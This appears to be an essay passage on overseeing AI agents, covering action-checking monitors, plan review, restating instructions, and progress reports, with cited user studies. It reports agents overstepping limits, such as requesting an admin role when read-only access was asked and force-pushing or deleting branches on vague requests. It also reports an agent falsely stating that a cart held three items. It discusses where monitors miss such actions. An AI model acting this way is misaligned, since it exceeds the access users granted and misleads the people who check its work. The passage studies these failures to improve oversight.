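The check is a second AI model that compares the agent's next action with what the user said. In the design Anthropic describes, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read.

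In one case inside the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. The check blocked the action because the role granted much more access than the person had requested.

Unlike that request, which stated its limit, "third-quarter sales report" doesn't specify fiscal or calendar quarters, so a checker that reads the same words may interpret them as the agent did and accept July to September. The checker may even know less than the agent, since it would not have seen the guide that prescribes fiscal quarters even if the agent had found it. The manager could avoid this by putting the rule in the project's standing instructions, which both the agent and the checker read.

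Much of the manager's job would never reach the check, because Claude Code generally lets an agent read data and edit files in its working folder without review. The email to the sales team probably would reach it, but Anthropic built the check to stop destructive or unauthorised actions, and sending the report is neither.

A check can still catch some misreadings without knowing the right interpretation, by requiring the user to name the target. Under Anthropic's rules, anything the agent chooses itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up old branches" doesn't specify which branches, so the check should block the agent from deleting them from the server. Similarly, "you can force-push" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's shared history unless the user names the branch. The check will sometimes block an agent that guessed correctly, but a blocked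 deletion usually does less harm than a wrong one.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but, like the agent, misread the request, and it wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force push.

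The automatic mode also has a drawback that the tester study couldn't show. According to Anthropic's guide, it nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The mode may therefore let more misreadings through, even if it blocks more dangerous commands.

A limit the user states, such as "don't push", can also be lost, because the check looks for those words in the conversation each time and compaction can remove them. Compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction about her email in the same way. The guide recommends a rule in the settings for anything that must never happen.

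### Planning together in practice

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a web agent that shows the user an editable plan and waits for approval. Seven of the 12 people who tried it added their own preferences to plans before the agent carried them out.

In a separate test on 162 tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when it could work with a simulated user. Plan review may explain only part of this gain, because the simulated user had notes from a human-written solution, could help when the agent got stuck, and gave the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks.

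In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with and without a plan mode. Each of 24 people did two similar tasks in Excel, such as making a household budget and a weekly schedule, one with plan mode and one without. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions, proposed a plan and changed nothing until the user told it to go ahead.

| Average per task | With plan mode | Without |
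|---|---|---|
| Total time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Requirements given unprompted | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Requirements given in answer to a question | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Requirements given after seeing the plan | 0.7 | – |
| Requirements given after seeing the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

With the plan mode, users told the agent more before it started and corrected it less afterwards. But most of the extra information came from the questions. Only 10 of the 24 users changed the first plan, and reviewing the plan led them to add less than one requirement per task. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without the plan mode, and users were about equally satisfied with them, although they preferred working with the plan mode.

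The extra minute and a half seems to have brought little benefit here because the tasks took about ten minutes and users could correct any mistake with another message, so a misreading did little harm. Plan review should help more when an agent works for an hour or emails the result to colleagues, though the study tested neither case. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reviews the plan when the request is vague and the agent is about to do "a ton of work".

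### Repeating instructions back

People who hand over work to each other take a similar precaution. At the end of a hospital shift, one doctor tells the next about each patient, and a mistake in this handover can affect treatment all night. I-PASS, a method for these handovers, covers the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of things to do, and what might go wrong. It ends with *synthesis by receiver*, in which the incoming doctor restates what they heard.

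*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports on a study by Starmer and colleagues in nine residency programmes in the United States and Canada. After the hospitals introduced I-PASS, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%.

These figures can't show how much the restatement helped, because the hospitals introduced all five parts together. Better handovers also don't always lead to measurably better results. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 handovers and found lasting improvements in eight of nine quality measures, but no significant change in readmissions.

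An agent's plan restates the user's request, and it helps only if it adds something to the user's words. If a doctor is told to "watch his pressure" and repeats the phrase, that shows only that they heard the words. If they reply "I'll check his blood pressure every hour and call you if it drops below 90", the doctor who gave the instruction can tell whether they understood it.

### Plans that hide the misreading

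If the first step of the plan had been "Pull the Q3 sales figures", the manager would have read "Q3" as the fiscal quarter and approved the step. The agent would then have started work under the same misreading, with the manager's permission. Short plans are particularly likely to repeat the user's words. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps.

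A long plan can have the same problem if its detail doesn't show how the agent interpreted the request. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects. They mostly described implementation steps, the files involved and how to test the result, and none dealt with clarifying the requirements. A developer can learn from such a plan exactly which lines the agent will change without learning that the agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling.

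Developers have found ways to make misunderstandings easier to spot in plans. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes one developer who wrote a "change contract" listing the expected behaviour, the files the agent could change and what it must not touch. Others had several agents plan the same task and looked for disagreements between the plans. This could expose an ambiguity that no single agent had noticed, unless all the agents made the same assumption.

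Extra detail makes a plan harder to read. Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found its plans wordy or thought they put too much into one step, and Mozannar and colleagues warn that a plan with many steps may take too much effort to edit. The Excel agent's instructions seem a good compromise. They limit a plan to seven one-sentence steps without technical details. If the user doesn't answer a question, the agent makes an assumption and states it in the plan.

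Even a short plan doesn't help if people approve whatever looks sensible. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent based on GPT-3.5, a much older model, for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the six tasks came with flawed plans. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one.

Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. In a currency task, the original plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it never completed the task. When participants could edit the plan, the agent succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases. But some participants damaged correct plans. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate fell from around 92% to around 79%.

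These results probably understate how well people would catch a misreading of their own request. The tasks came from an existing dataset, so participants had to compare the plan with somebody else's instructions. The flaw in the currency plan also mattered only because of how that agent worked, whereas the manager can see that "July to September" is wrong without knowing how the agent works.

### Gaps that nobody saw beforehand

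Some gaps don't appear in any plan because neither the user nor the agent knows about them yet. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions with the 12 Magentic-UI users in more detail. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, even though users could review and edit the plan first.

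In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Two users noticed this, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Before the agent opens the website, neither it nor a user who has never looked up the prices has a reason to bring up where the user lives.

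Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mozannar and colleagues found that their agents sometimes did more in a step than its description suggested. A user who approved "update the dashboard" may therefore still want to approve the change itself if other people rely on the dashboard.

### Progress reports and milestones

The user needs to review the work while it is under way to catch gaps that appear after it starts. At a *milestone*, the agent stops and waits for the user to look at what it has done so far. In a *progress report*, the agent gives the user the same information without stopping.

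The manager's agent could stop after 10 actions, when it has the first table. If the table starts with July, the agent has wasted about 4 minutes of machine time instead of 20, and nobody else has seen the wrong figures. Stopping at a milestone also helps users who can't say what they want until they see an example. In the Excel study, 6 of the 24 users had the agent carry out only part of the plan before they looked at the result.

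But if the manager is in a meeting, the agent has to wait. A progress report causes no delay, but it works only if the manager reads it before the agent sends the email. Most of the Magentic-UI users wanted to do other things while the agent worked, so many progress reports would probably go unread until the agent had finished.

Whether a progress report reveals a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. One Magentic-UI user ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent reported in its log that all three items were in the cart, and the user believed it, but the cart contained only two. The agent hadn't noticed its execution error, so its report was wrong too. When an agent misreads a request, an accurate report can still expose the problem. For example, the manager can see what went wrong from the report "Added up sales for July to September".

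Listing the agent's assumptions in the report, instead of just its steps, helps people notice wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed completed agent tasks to 12 people in three formats. Participants recognised wrong answers 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions, but only 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. Each format was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

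The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Listing assumptions may reassure people who don't check whether they are true.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who reviewed a programming agent's work. The reviewers readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed faults that didn't, while feeling sure of their judgment. A report on the wrong quarter doesn't make a test fail either, but the manager reading it only has to notice the word "July", which is easier than finding a fault in code.

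Another AI could look for such choices on the user's behalf. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for monitors that read the record of a long run and pick out important choices the agent never mentioned to the user. Such a monitor would only have to detect that the aquarium's price depends on where the family lives and that nobody had asked, so it wouldn't need the answer itself.
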